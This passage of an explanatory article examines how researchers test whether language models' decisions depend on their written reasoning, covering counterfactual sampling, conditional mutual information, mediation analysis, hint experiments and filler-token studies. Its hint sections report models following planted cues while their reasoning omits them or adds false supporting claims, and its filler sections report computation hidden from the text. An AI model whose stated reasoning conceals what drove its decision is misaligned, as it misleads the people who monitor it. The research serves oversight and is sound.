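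*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and generates "Maxwell" as a guess. The name is now part of the text, and people who name an author usually know who it is. The model may therefore continue as though Maxwell were certainly the author.

The hidden cause can also be the author's skill. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Opening with a diamond wins only if two more diamonds follow, so players who choose at random win a quarter of those games. Two-thirds of the winning games therefore open with a heart. A model that learned from random players and must produce a winning game also opens with a heart two-thirds of the time, even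 though it would have followed an opening diamond with two more. Similarly, a model might avoid a long argument because the people it learned from would usually have made a mistake in it.

The size of this effect depends on the input and on training. Ortega and colleagues expect little difference if the input already reveals most of what the author knew. They also warn that adding a model's own text to its training corpus would only confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes self-delusion in the limit. Developers train reasoning models in a broadly similar way, so there is some reason to expect a weaker effect in those models. But the proof concerns an idealised procedure and the experiments used simple games, so neither shows how much of the effect remains in a commercial model.

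Unfamiliar text causes a separate difficulty. The network returns a probability for every decision after any r, even a cake recipe or a page of random digits, but training has shaped these probabilities only for text similar to the training data. Pasting in a recipe is still an intervention, but the result may reveal little about how the model normally decides, which is why experimenters distinguish on-policy from off-policy replacement. More varied training data can help with unfamiliar text, but it would not fix self-delusion, which Ortega and colleagues show can affect even a perfect predictor of the training data.

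### What would have happened in one particular run

Suppose the refund model wrote r₁ and declined, and the customer asks whether it would have approved in that run if it had written r₂. Replacing r₁ with r₂ shows that the model approves in 80% of new runs, but doesn't settle what it would have done with the random numbers that the sampler drew in the original run.

Questions like this are *counterfactual*. The usual method, as Kaddour and colleagues describe it, is to infer the random numbers from what happened, change the reasoning, and recompute the decision with the same numbers. This requires a model of the sampler.

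A common choice is the Gumbel-max construction, which Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* for questions about medical treatment. For each candidate token, the sampler draws a number V uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the noise −log(−log V), and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.

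The table works through two possible runs, with "decline" and "approve" as the only tokens. Each pair of numbers gives "decline" first.

| | Noise | Totals after r₁ | Totals after r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.2 and 0.3 | 1.09 and −2.00, declines | −0.41 and 0.08, approves |
| Run 2 | 2.0 and 0.1 | 1.89 and −2.20, declines | 0.39 and −0.12, declines |

If the model wrote r₁ both times, the two runs look identical in the log, even though r₂ would have led to approval in the first and refusal in the second. If the noise was recorded, we can determine which decision r₂ would have led to in each run. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this by storing the state of the random number generator at each token. They note that reusing the original seed isn't enough when the texts differ in length, because the random numbers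 then line up with different tokens. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recorded noise after changing the target score in a prompt, to produce a similar piece of student writing at a different level.

If the noise was not recorded, one can infer which noise values fit the observed text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does. It helps that the size of the highest total is independent of which token has it, as *TACC* (2026) describes. One can therefore draw the highest total first and then draw the others conditional on being below it.

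With two tokens, only the difference between the noise values matters. The model declines after r₁ if the noise for "decline" exceeds the noise for "approve" by more than log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. After r₂, the difference must exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Any draw that makes the model decline after r₂ therefore also makes it decline after r₁. Of the runs that declined after r₁, 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, would also have declined after r₂, so a customer declined after r₁ would have had about a 78% chance of approval after r₂.

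Another sampler with the same probabilities gives a different answer. It draws one number v uniformly between 0 and 1. After r₁ it declines if v is below 0.9, and after r₂ it declines if v is above 0.8, so the probabilities of refusal are still 0.9 and 0.2. But a run that declined after r₁ would have declined after r₂ only if v lay between 0.8 and 0.9, which is true of 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, of such runs. We could not distinguish the two samplers from logged decisions or by experimenting on the reasoning, because both have the same p(y | x, r) for every r. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that the sampling mechanism doesn't affect the answers to questions about interventions, but that counterfactual questions have no single answer unless the mechanism is specified.

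Researchers who prefer the Gumbel construction usually appeal to *counterfactual stability*. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a sampler that picked token A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4. If a change raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the sampler should still pick A. Similarly, if the refund model approved after r₁, it would certainly have approved after r₂, because r₂ makes approval more likely.

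Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that this builds in a preference for outcomes close to the actual one. That preference is unhelpful to someone looking for changes that would have altered the output. He treats each token as truly random, so no hidden noise carries over from the actual run. On his approach, we run the model again with r₂, and the probability of refusal is 0.2. Measurement can't settle this disagreement, but interventions are enough to test whether decisions depend on the reasoning in general.

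Replaying noise also ties the answer to particular tokens. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model playing an adventure game. The model picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In another scene option 2 is to face a lion, but the inferred noise still favours the token "2". Replacing only the reasoning avoids this problem, because the input stays the same and the options keep their meaning. At temperature zero the noise has no effect, so a single run with r₂ shows what the model would have decided.

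## Measuring how much of the decision goes through the reasoning

Replacing the reasoning shows whether it affects the decision, but not how much of the decision goes through it. Researchers use two kinds of measure for that, which can give opposite results for the same model. One, from information theory, is how much better we can predict a model's decision on a given input if we also know the reasoning it wrote. The other, from mediation analysis, splits the effect of changing the input into a part that goes through the reasoning and a part that doesn't.

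### Conditional mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Capital letters stand for quantities that vary from run to run. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the decision once we know the input, and H(Y | X, R) is the average uncertainty once we know both the input and the reasoning. The difference between them is the *conditional mutual information* I(Y; R | X), so that:

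H(Y | X) = H(Y | X, R) + I(Y; R | X)

I(Y; R | X) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the decision is independent of the reasoning given the input.

All three loan models approve application x with probability 0.6, so the decision has an entropy of 0.971 bits. Model C approves with probability 0.8 after favourable reasoning (0.722 bits) and 0.3 after unfavourable reasoning (0.881 bits). It writes favourable reasoning in 60% of runs, so the average remaining entropy is 0.6 × 0.722 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.786 bits. Knowing the reasoning therefore reduces uncertainty about the decision by 0.971 − 0.786 = 0.185 bits.

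| Application x | Uncertainty without the reasoning | Uncertainty with the reasoning | Information from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |
| Model C | 0.971 | 0.786 | 0.185 |

Because the input is fixed, the application can't be a confounder here. But in the pooled log of both applications, Model A's reasoning would appear to supply 0.020 bits.

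Model C's reasoning accounts for only 19% of the decision's 0.971 bits of entropy, even though favourable reasoning raises the probability of approval from 0.3 to 0.8. Entropy measures how hard the decision is to predict, and it is still hard to predict at either probability. The 19% is not the share of decisions that the reasoning caused.

Swapping the roles of input and reasoning gives I(Y; X | R), which is zero under full mediation. It is 0.105 bits for Model A, 0 for Model B and 0.037 for Model C when the two applications are equally common. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) bases two metrics on the same two independence conditions. "Causal importance of reasoning" is about whether the answer depends on the reasoning once the question is known, and "sufficiency of reasoning" is about whether the answer still depends on the question once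 the reasoning is known.

For a yes-or-no decision, an experimenter can estimate I(Y; R | x) even if no reasoning text is sampled twice. They sample perhaps 100 texts for one input and record the network's probability of approval after each. The estimate is the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy of the individual probabilities. This estimate is too low on average when there are few texts, and it is always zero with only one.

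Greedy decoding produces that situation. At temperature zero, Model B writes favourable reasoning about x in every run and always approves. Because the decision never varies, I(Y; R | x) is zero, as it is for Model A. Yet Model B would reject the application if someone pasted in unfavourable reasoning. A value of zero therefore doesn't show that the decision stage ignores the reasoning, because the reasoning may never have varied.

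The same problem arises in milder form whenever a model nearly always reasons the same way. If Model B wrote favourable reasoning in 99% of runs on x, the information would fall from 0.971 to 0.081 bits even though its decision stage had not changed. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing the mix of texts. If half are favourable and half unfavourable, Model B scores one bit and Model A still scores zero. But the result then measures how much the reasoning could affect the decision, rather than how much it contributes in ordinary runs.

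### Entropy along a chain of reasoning

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) starts from the factorisation p(r | x) p(y | x, r) and defines the usefulness of reasoning as I(Y; R | X). GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote step-by-step solutions to competition problems from the MATH benchmark. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, received each problem with the first few steps of a solution, followed by the reference answer one token at a time. Guo recorded the entropy of Qwen3-8B's prediction at each answer token, averaged these values, and repeated the procedure with one more solution step included.

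The entropy fell steadily along solutions that ended in the correct answer. Along incorrect solutions, it stayed flat or rose in the subjects where Qwen2.5-32B was least accurate. In the model's stronger subjects, entropy sometimes fell along incorrect solutions too, but it stayed higher than for correct ones. Incorrect solutions were also longer. Guo suggests that a program sampling many solutions could drop those whose entropy doesn't fall.

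That may be a useful way to save computation, but it doesn't measure whether the model that wrote a solution based its answer on that solution. The entropy measures the uncertainty of Qwen3-8B, which only read the text. A solution could be very informative to Qwen3-8B even if GPT-4o had settled on the answer before writing it.

Guo's baseline also differs from the one in the formula. It is the uncertainty of a model that has to answer without reasoning, while H(Y | X) is computed from answer probabilities averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. Suppose Model B, made to answer at once, would approve x with probability 0.99. Reasoning would then reduce its entropy by only 0.08 bits, although I(Y; R | x) is 0.971 bits.

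Reasoning can also affect a decision while raising its entropy. Model C normally rejects the weaker application x′, with an entropy of 0.722 bits. After favourable reasoning, it approves x′ with probability 0.6, and the entropy rises to 0.971 bits because the reasoning has moved the model away from a fairly certain rejection. Only the average reduction in entropy over all reasoning texts is guaranteed not to be negative, and for Model C on x′ it is 0.153 bits.

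The definition also doesn't specify whether Y is the model's own decision or the correct answer. Guo asks how much information the reasoning adds about the correct answer beyond what the question contains. Strictly, it adds none, because a mathematics problem determines its answer. The entropy can fall only because Qwen3-8B can't work out everything the problem implies in one step.

*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves a general version of this for a program that tries to diagnose a pupil's misconception in algebra from a problem and the pupil's answer. If a fixed model generates its reasoning from only the problem, the answer and random numbers, the reasoning adds no information about the true misconception, however long it is. Likewise, given the loan application, Model B's reasoning adds no information about whether the applicant will repay, even though it completely determines whether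 the bank grants the loan.

Guo also tried a measure based on the correct answer, the average negative log probability that Qwen3-8B gave to the answer's tokens. It did not differ consistently between correct and incorrect solutions, and it was often lower for incorrect ones, meaning that Qwen3-8B gave the correct answer a higher probability after an incorrect solution than after a correct one. This makes it doubtful that the fall in entropy measures information about the correct answer.

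Part of the fall may come from copying, since the last steps of a solution usually state the answer. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, fed shortened reasoning back to models and found that between a quarter and a half of the resulting accuracy came from answers restated in the text. After they removed those answers, no method of choosing which tokens to keep did better than keeping one random block of consecutive tokens.

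The entropy of the reasoning can be a misleading measure of how much the decision depends on it. The uncertainty at each token mixes whether to write a connective such as "wait", which connective to write, and what substantive point to make. In models trained heavily on mathematics or on the output of a stronger reasoner, connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of positions. So a model's reasoning on the same input can vary a lot while the considerations in it hardly change. Varied reasoning allows I(Y; R | x) to be large but doesn't guarantee it.

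### Rewarding what the reasoning adds to the prompt

Conditional mutual information can also serve as a training objective. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, use it to make reasoning shorter. They start from the *information bottleneck*, a method for compressing an input into a representation that keeps only what is relevant to some target. With the reasoning as the representation, the method minimises:

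I(X; R) − μ I(Y; R)

The term I(X; R) is the amount the reasoning reveals about the input, I(Y; R) is the amount it reveals about the answer, and μ sets the balance between them. But a transformer can still attend to the prompt when it answers, so reasoning that repeats the prompt earns credit for telling the model something it already has. Massoli and colleagues therefore treat the prompt as side information, which is available to the answering stage at no cost, and maximise:

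I(Y; R | X) − β I(X; R)

They call this the *conditional information bottleneck*. It rewards the reasoning for what it adds once the prompt is known.

The loan models all write the same reasoning, so I(X; R) is 0.125 bits for each of them and doesn't distinguish them. Unconditional information is a spurious 0.020 bits for Model A. Conditional information, averaged over the two applications, is 0 for Model A, 0.169 bits for Model C and 0.846 bits for Model B.

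The paper says that the ordinary bottleneck assumes the chain Y ↔ X ↔ Z, and that this makes the reasoning (Z) the only channel through which information flows from the prompt (X) to the answer (Y). But the middle variable in a chain separates the other two, so the printed chain means that the answer is independent of the reasoning given the prompt. The text describes full mediation, which would be X ↔ Z ↔ Y. The paper's appendix gives the correct interpretation of the printed chain, explaining that it fails because the answer depends on the reasoning as well as on the prompt.

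Y is also the reference answer here, and Massoli and colleagues assume that each question has exactly one, so H(Y | X) is zero and no reasoning can add information about Y. They avoid this in their derivation by requiring the model's answers, averaged over its reasoning, to have the same distribution as the reference answers. With one correct answer per question, only a model that is always right would meet that requirement.

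The training program gives the model one point for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for every token of reasoning. A second language model, which isn't given the prompt, assigns each token a probability, and less probable tokens get a larger penalty. If all tokens were equally probable under that model, this would be an ordinary length penalty.

This worked well as compression. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of the small reasoning model DeepScaleR-1.5B rose from 44.8% to 46.3%, while its reasoning shrank from 6,747 tokens to 5,101. For a larger model, DLER-7B, the reasoning became 16% shorter and accuracy barely changed (54.4% and 54.5%).

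But the reward doesn't compare the answer with what the model would have said after different reasoning. A model that answered correctly from the prompt alone, without using its reasoning, would get the full point, and the per-token penalty would train it to write less. Higher accuracy with shorter reasoning is therefore no evidence that the remaining reasoning determines the answer.

### Direct and indirect effects

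Mediation analysis begins with a change of input, such as replacing application x′ with x. The loan models approve x′ with probability 0.2 and x with probability 0.6, so the *total effect* of the change is 0.40. To divide this up, one needs a mixed case, in which the model receives one application together with reasoning written for the other. Let P(a, b) be the probability of approval when the model decides on application a after reading reasoning it wrote for application b:

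P(a, b) = Σᵣ p(r | b) p(approve | a, r)

The effects of changing x′ to x are then:

- total effect: P(x, x) − P(x′, x′)
- natural direct effect: P(x, x′) − P(x′, x′)
- natural indirect effect: P(x′, x) − P(x′, x′)

The direct effect is how much the decision changes when the application changes from x′ to x but the reasoning is still what the model would write for x′. The indirect effect is how much the decision changes when the application stays x′ but the reasoning is what the model would write for x. Both are called "natural" because the experimenter uses whatever mixture of reasoning the model would have produced, instead of choosing one text.

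If a drug prevents strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, its direct effect depends on how patients would fare if they took the drug but had the blood pressure they would have had without it. Nobody can observe this mixed case in a medical study. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that the data therefore don't determine the natural effects even when the total effect is known, though they can limit the possible range. With a language model, an experimenter can create the mixed case by pasting the reasoning for x′ below application x and running the model.

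For Model C, the mixed case P(x, x′) is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, which gives a direct effect of 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. The table adds Model D, with the same reasoning stage and overall approval rates as the others. It approves x with probability 0.9 after favourable reasoning and 0.15 after unfavourable reasoning, and x′ with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, respectively.

| | x with reasoning for x′ | x′ with reasoning for x | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Interaction |
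|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Model D | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Model D's direct and indirect effects add up to 0.30, which is 0.10 less than the total effect of 0.40. The remaining 0.10 is an *interaction*, which appears only when the application and the reasoning change together. Favourable reasoning raises the chance of approval by 0.75 for x, the stronger application, but only by 0.50 for x′. The difference of 0.25, multiplied by the 0.4 increase in the probability of favourable reasoning, gives 0.10.

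There's no neutral way to assign the interaction to either the direct or the indirect effect. Pearl shows in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. For Model D, changing x back to x′ while keeping the reasoning for x lowers approval from 0.60 to 0.40, a direct effect of −0.20. Subtracting this from the indirect effect of 0.20 gives the total effect of 0.40, with the interaction now counted in the direct part.

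One could equally measure the indirect effect with application x in place, as P(x, x) − P(x, x′), which is 0.30. The reasoning would then account for 75% of Model D's total effect instead of 50%. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) notes that, in statistical models generally, the split is not unique when there is an interaction. Anyone reporting the share of the effect that goes through the reasoning therefore needs to state which pair the calculation starts from.

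An experimenter can also fix the reasoning at one chosen text, which blocks the indirect path, and change only the application. This gives a *controlled* direct effect. For Model D it is 0.30 with favourable reasoning and 0.05 with unfavourable reasoning, a difference that the single figure of 0.10 does not show. Pearl notes that there is no matching controlled indirect effect, because no variable can be fixed to block the direct path.

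Mediation analysis can detect dependence that conditional mutual information misses. At temperature zero, Model B always writes favourable reasoning about application x and unfavourable reasoning about application x′. Once the application is known, the reasoning provides zero bits of information about the decision, but the indirect effect through the reasoning is 1 because swapping the reasoning flips the decision.

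Conversely, the indirect effect can be zero even when the decision depends on the reasoning. If the models write favourable reasoning for a third application with probability 0.6, as they do for x, then changing x to this application leaves the mixture of reasoning the same. The indirect effect is therefore zero even for Model B, whose reasoning still supplies 0.971 bits. This is because an indirect effect measures how much a particular change in the input affects the decision by changing the reasoning.

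### Swapping questions and reasoning

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applied this analysis to twelve language models that are now old. GPT-4 wrote an altered version of each question, for instance changing "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?", and the researchers filtered out poor ones by hand. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, they had each model write reasoning for both versions, then paired each version of the question with the reasoning for the other.

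Each effect is a fall in accuracy compared with giving the model the original question and reasoning. The indirect effect is the fall when the model gets the original question with reasoning for the altered one, and the direct effect is the fall when it gets the altered question with the original reasoning. The table gives both in percentage points.

| | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
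|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal Understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use their reasoning, and they then train small models to follow it more closely. The table shows that the balance varies by model and task. But the two columns for a model don't add up to its total effect, because both effects start from the original pair and an interaction enters each of them. On Model D, this method would give an indirect effect of 0.30 and a direct effect of 0.20, which add up to 0.50, more than the total effect of 0.40.

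Measuring accuracy also misses some changes in the decision, such as when different reasoning moves a model from one wrong answer to another.

On GSM8K, the indirect effect was much lower for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT. When Paul and colleagues looked at the responses, they found that GPT-4 tended to treat the swapped-in steps as mistaken and write correct ones. Its answer may then have followed from the new steps. The low indirect effect therefore shows that GPT-4 could reject reasoning that didn't fit the question, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 ignores reasoning that fits.

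The same difficulty affects any mixed pair that the model would rarely encounter. Suppose the reasoning for x′ refers to an income of £20,000 and is pasted below application x, which states an income of £60,000. The model might ignore the reasoning because of the mismatch, and the measurement would then understate the indirect effect in ordinary runs. It might also treat the lower income as a correction to the application, and the measurement would then overstate the effect. The problem doesn't arise in the loan example, because the model might write either kind of reasoning for either application. But real reasoning usually repeats details of its own question.

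An experimenter can check how likely the model was to write the pasted text, because the network gives a probability for every token in it. If the text is far less probable after x than the texts the model normally writes there, the result is better evidence of how the model handles a mismatch than of how it usually decides.

The measured effects also depend on which model wrote the reasoning, so a measurement with another model's reasoning can't simply replace one with the model's own. Paul and colleagues ran further tests with reasoning written by GPT-4. They call these tests "controlled", though not in Pearl's sense. ChatGPT's indirect effect on StrategyQA was 15.3 points with its own reasoning but only 2.6 with GPT-4's. On GSM8K, the indirect effect hardly changed, from 56.3 to 57.8, but the direct effect rose from 1.0 to 16.6.

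In these further tests, the base version of LLaMA-2-7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points on GSM8K and a direct effect of 8.5, while the chat version had an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7. Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage models from following their reasoning. ChatGPT was also trained on human feedback but had one of the largest indirect effects on GSM8K, so this training can't be the whole explanation.

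### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Adding a hint to a question changes the input without making the old reasoning irrelevant, so it produces more natural mixed pairs than swapping the question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use such hints to re-examine the planted-cue test, which counts reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention a cue that swayed the answer. The hints pointed to answers the model would not otherwise have given.

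Zaman and Srivastava used three kinds of hint. The "Professor" hint is a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain option. The "Metadata" hint puts the answer in machine-readable tags. The "Black Squares" hint marks the correct options in several worked examples with black squares and marks one option in the question the same way. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and gemma-3-4b-it on StrategyQA and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. They repeated the tests on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA with Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B.

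The standard test gave very poor results. On ARC-Easy, the Metadata hint made gemma-3-4b-it switch to the hinted answer on 2,282 of 2,376 questions, and its reasoning counted as not mentioning the hint in 2,272 of those cases.

They then asked how much of the hint's effect ran through reasoning that didn't mention it. Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with the hint, and let r and r_h be the reasoning that the model wrote for each. With p_h as the probability that the model gives to the hinted option, and the average taken over questions:

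direct effect = average of p_h(x_h, r) − p_h(x, r)

indirect effect = average of p_h(x, r_h) − p_h(x, r)

The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote under the hint's influence. For the three smaller models with the Professor hint, this effect was significantly different from zero on every set of questions, so the reasoning passed on part of the hint's influence even though it didn't mention the hint.

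In their examples, some reasoning written under a hint contained false statements that supported the hinted answer, and some stretched the meaning of a term. In one case, the reasoning treated an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay free of obstacles. Similarly, an applicant's district influenced the loan model's decision, but its reasoning mentioned only income. Zaman and Srivastava call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful. Under either label, it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model had followed a hint.

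The indirect effect was often no larger than the direct effect. With the Professor hint, the direct effect was significantly larger for gemma-3-4b-it on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while the opposite held for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The direct effect was generally larger with the Metadata hint, and the indirect effect was larger with Black Squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata tags state an answer, which the model can copy and then justify, while a pattern of black squares is subtler and may influence the answer through the reasoning. This fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

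A language model judged whether reasoning acknowledged a hint, but it found only 31% of the acknowledgements in 100 cases that the researchers labelled by hand. Some reasoning classed as silent about the hint may therefore have mentioned it, which would make an indirect effect less surprising. The mediation analysis seems to have used a stricter filter. It excluded Qwen-3-32B from the Professor test on OpenbookQA because all of that model's reasoning contained words related to the hint.

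Both formulas start from the plain question with its own reasoning, so they leave out any interaction between the hint and the reasoning. This could matter for Qwen-3-32B. With the Metadata hint, its indirect effect was negative on both sets of questions, meaning that reasoning written with the hint present made the hinted option less likely once the hint was removed. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the reasoning of such models may suppress such a hint. Yet Qwen-3-32B switched to the hinted answer on 173 of 229 StrategyQA questions. If the reasoning alone made that answer less likely, the switches came from the direct effect, or from reasoning that favoured the hinted option only while the tags were still in the prompt. In either case, pasting the same reasoning below the plain question would not reproduce the decision, because the model needed to see the hint when it answered.

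## How the input and stored knowledge reach the decision directly

Information can reach a transformer's decision by three routes without passing through the written reasoning. The decision tokens can attend to the input tokens. They can also draw on hidden states at the reasoning positions, which may hold more information than the words there. And the trained parameters can supply facts and habits found in neither the input nor the reasoning. A measured direct effect is a single number, so it doesn't show which routes the information took.

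### Three routes through the network

All three routes follow from the way a transformer computes its hidden states, which Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, write out as a pair of equations. Let h(i, ℓ) be the hidden state at token position i after layer ℓ, with h(i, 0) the vector for the token itself. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer computes:

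a(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + Attn(h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1))

h(i, ℓ) = a(i, ℓ) + MLP(a(i, ℓ))

Attn is attention, which takes a weighted sum of information from every position up to i. MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the state at the latest position into probabilities for the next token.

When the model is about to write its decision, positions 1 to i cover the whole input x and the whole reasoning r. The decision can therefore take information directly from the loan application at every layer, whatever the reasoning contains. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, measured attention from the answer position in DeepSeek V3, a large open model, on questions it had to answer immediately. Most of it went to the instructions and worked examples at the top of the prompt. The question's share peaked at 15.8%,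 in layer 40. Attention shares show where a position gets its information, but not whether that information changes the answer. Some training methods block attention from the decision to the input, which closes this route but leaves the other two open.

The same equations apply at the reasoning positions. Suppose the bank's model writes "The income is adequate" about two applicants, one of whom recently defaulted on a debt. A reader sees the same words in both cases, but the network computed the states at those positions from different applications, and the state at "adequate" may carry information about the default. The decision can then depend on the default through that state, even if the model doesn't attend to the application when it generates the decision.

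Stored knowledge enters through Attn and MLP, because both contain trained parameters. If someone asks a model to add 93 to Mozart's age at death, the model has to supply the 35 itself, and it can use that number with or without writing it down. Learned habits can also affect the decision this way. A loan model with a learned bias against restaurants may decline one without mentioning the type of business in its reasoning. Editing x or r doesn't remove this knowledge, since the parameters stay the same.

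Tests that forbid written reasoning indicate how much a model can do with only the input and its parameters. In Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a person 3.5 minutes, and that the length of problem models could solve half the time had been doubling every nine months. The 3.5-minute figure is rough because Opus 4.5 also estimated how long people need. But it suggests that a capable model may not need its written reasoning for short problems.

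### Reasoning positions as working space

The formula p(y | x, r) needs no separate term for the hidden states, because x and r determine them. But it doesn't show which features of the two texts affect the decision or where in the network they do so.

In the mixed cases of mediation analysis, an experimenter pastes reasoning written for application x′ below application x, and the network recomputes the states at every pasted position with x in the context. Information about x can then reach the decision through those positions, and this counts as part of the direct effect. A large direct effect therefore doesn't mean that the decision tokens attended directly to the application.

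The decision can also depend on the positions r occupies without depending on its meaning. Each extra position gives the network another column of layers in which to compute something about the input, and later positions can use the results. Suppose the bank's model judges difficult applications correctly 90% of the time after any 200-token text, and 60% of the time after no text. Its decision doesn't depend on which 200-token text r is, but deleting r would lower its accuracy on these applications to 60%. RoT, the system that reasons in vectors, behaved in much the same way.

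According to the equations, a position can use another position's result only one layer further up, so a chain of hidden steps in this working space can't be longer than the number of layers. Adding positions lets the network run more steps in parallel but doesn't allow a longer chain. The model can continue the chain beyond this limit by writing a result down, because the written word enters again at the bottom of the network and the next step has all the layers available.

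### Filler tokens

Filler tokens let experimenters test the effect of r's token positions separately from the effect of its meaning. An experimenter asks a question, adds irrelevant text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, and makes the model answer immediately afterward. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any particular one.

Early results on filler tokens were mostly negative. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with special training and on problems whose parts can be computed in parallel. It also warned that the 2023 failures might not carry over to larger models.

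Newer models benefit from filler tokens without special training. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (2025), Greenblatt reports that filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave thirteen frontier models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. On arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 51.0% to 61.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 4.5 also rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B did not gain significantly from counting, and GPT-5.5 was almost perfect without it. Opus 4.6 gained the most, 30 points on arithmetic, but its provider doesn't let experimenters write the start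 of the model's answer, which may have skewed the sample. Baherwani and colleagues note that gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning.

Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks. The table gives accuracy without filler and with filler at lengths that worked well.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
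| One fact and a sum | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts and a sum | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon added together | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Value of one variable from several equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Higher accuracy alone doesn't prove that the network computes anything at the filler positions, because filler might just put the model in a different mode, as an odd prompt can. Brauer and colleagues have better evidence that it does. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected if the filler positions have to attend to the question. With 100 dots in place, attention from the answer position to the question fell to 3–4% in layer 40, and 18% went to the dots, which attended to the question.

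They also read the hidden states with a "logit lens", which converts a state from the middle of the network into token probabilities as if it were the final state. In the task with two facts, the first number tended to appear at early filler positions and the second at later ones, while the sum tended to appear in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing.

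To test whether the answer depends on these states, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that had the same number to add but different facts, such as Mozart's age and someone else's. They then copied the states' stored attention data at the filler positions from one question to the other. The text stayed the same, because both questions had the same 100 dots. The copying raised the first question's answer from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For the system of equations, the answer rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it in 6.4% of cases. The filler positions therefore influenced the answer but rarely determined it.

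Editing the words of r could not have revealed this, because the words were the same for every question and the states that differed do not appear in the text. The whole effect therefore counts as part of the direct route from the input to the decision, even though it passes through the positions of r.

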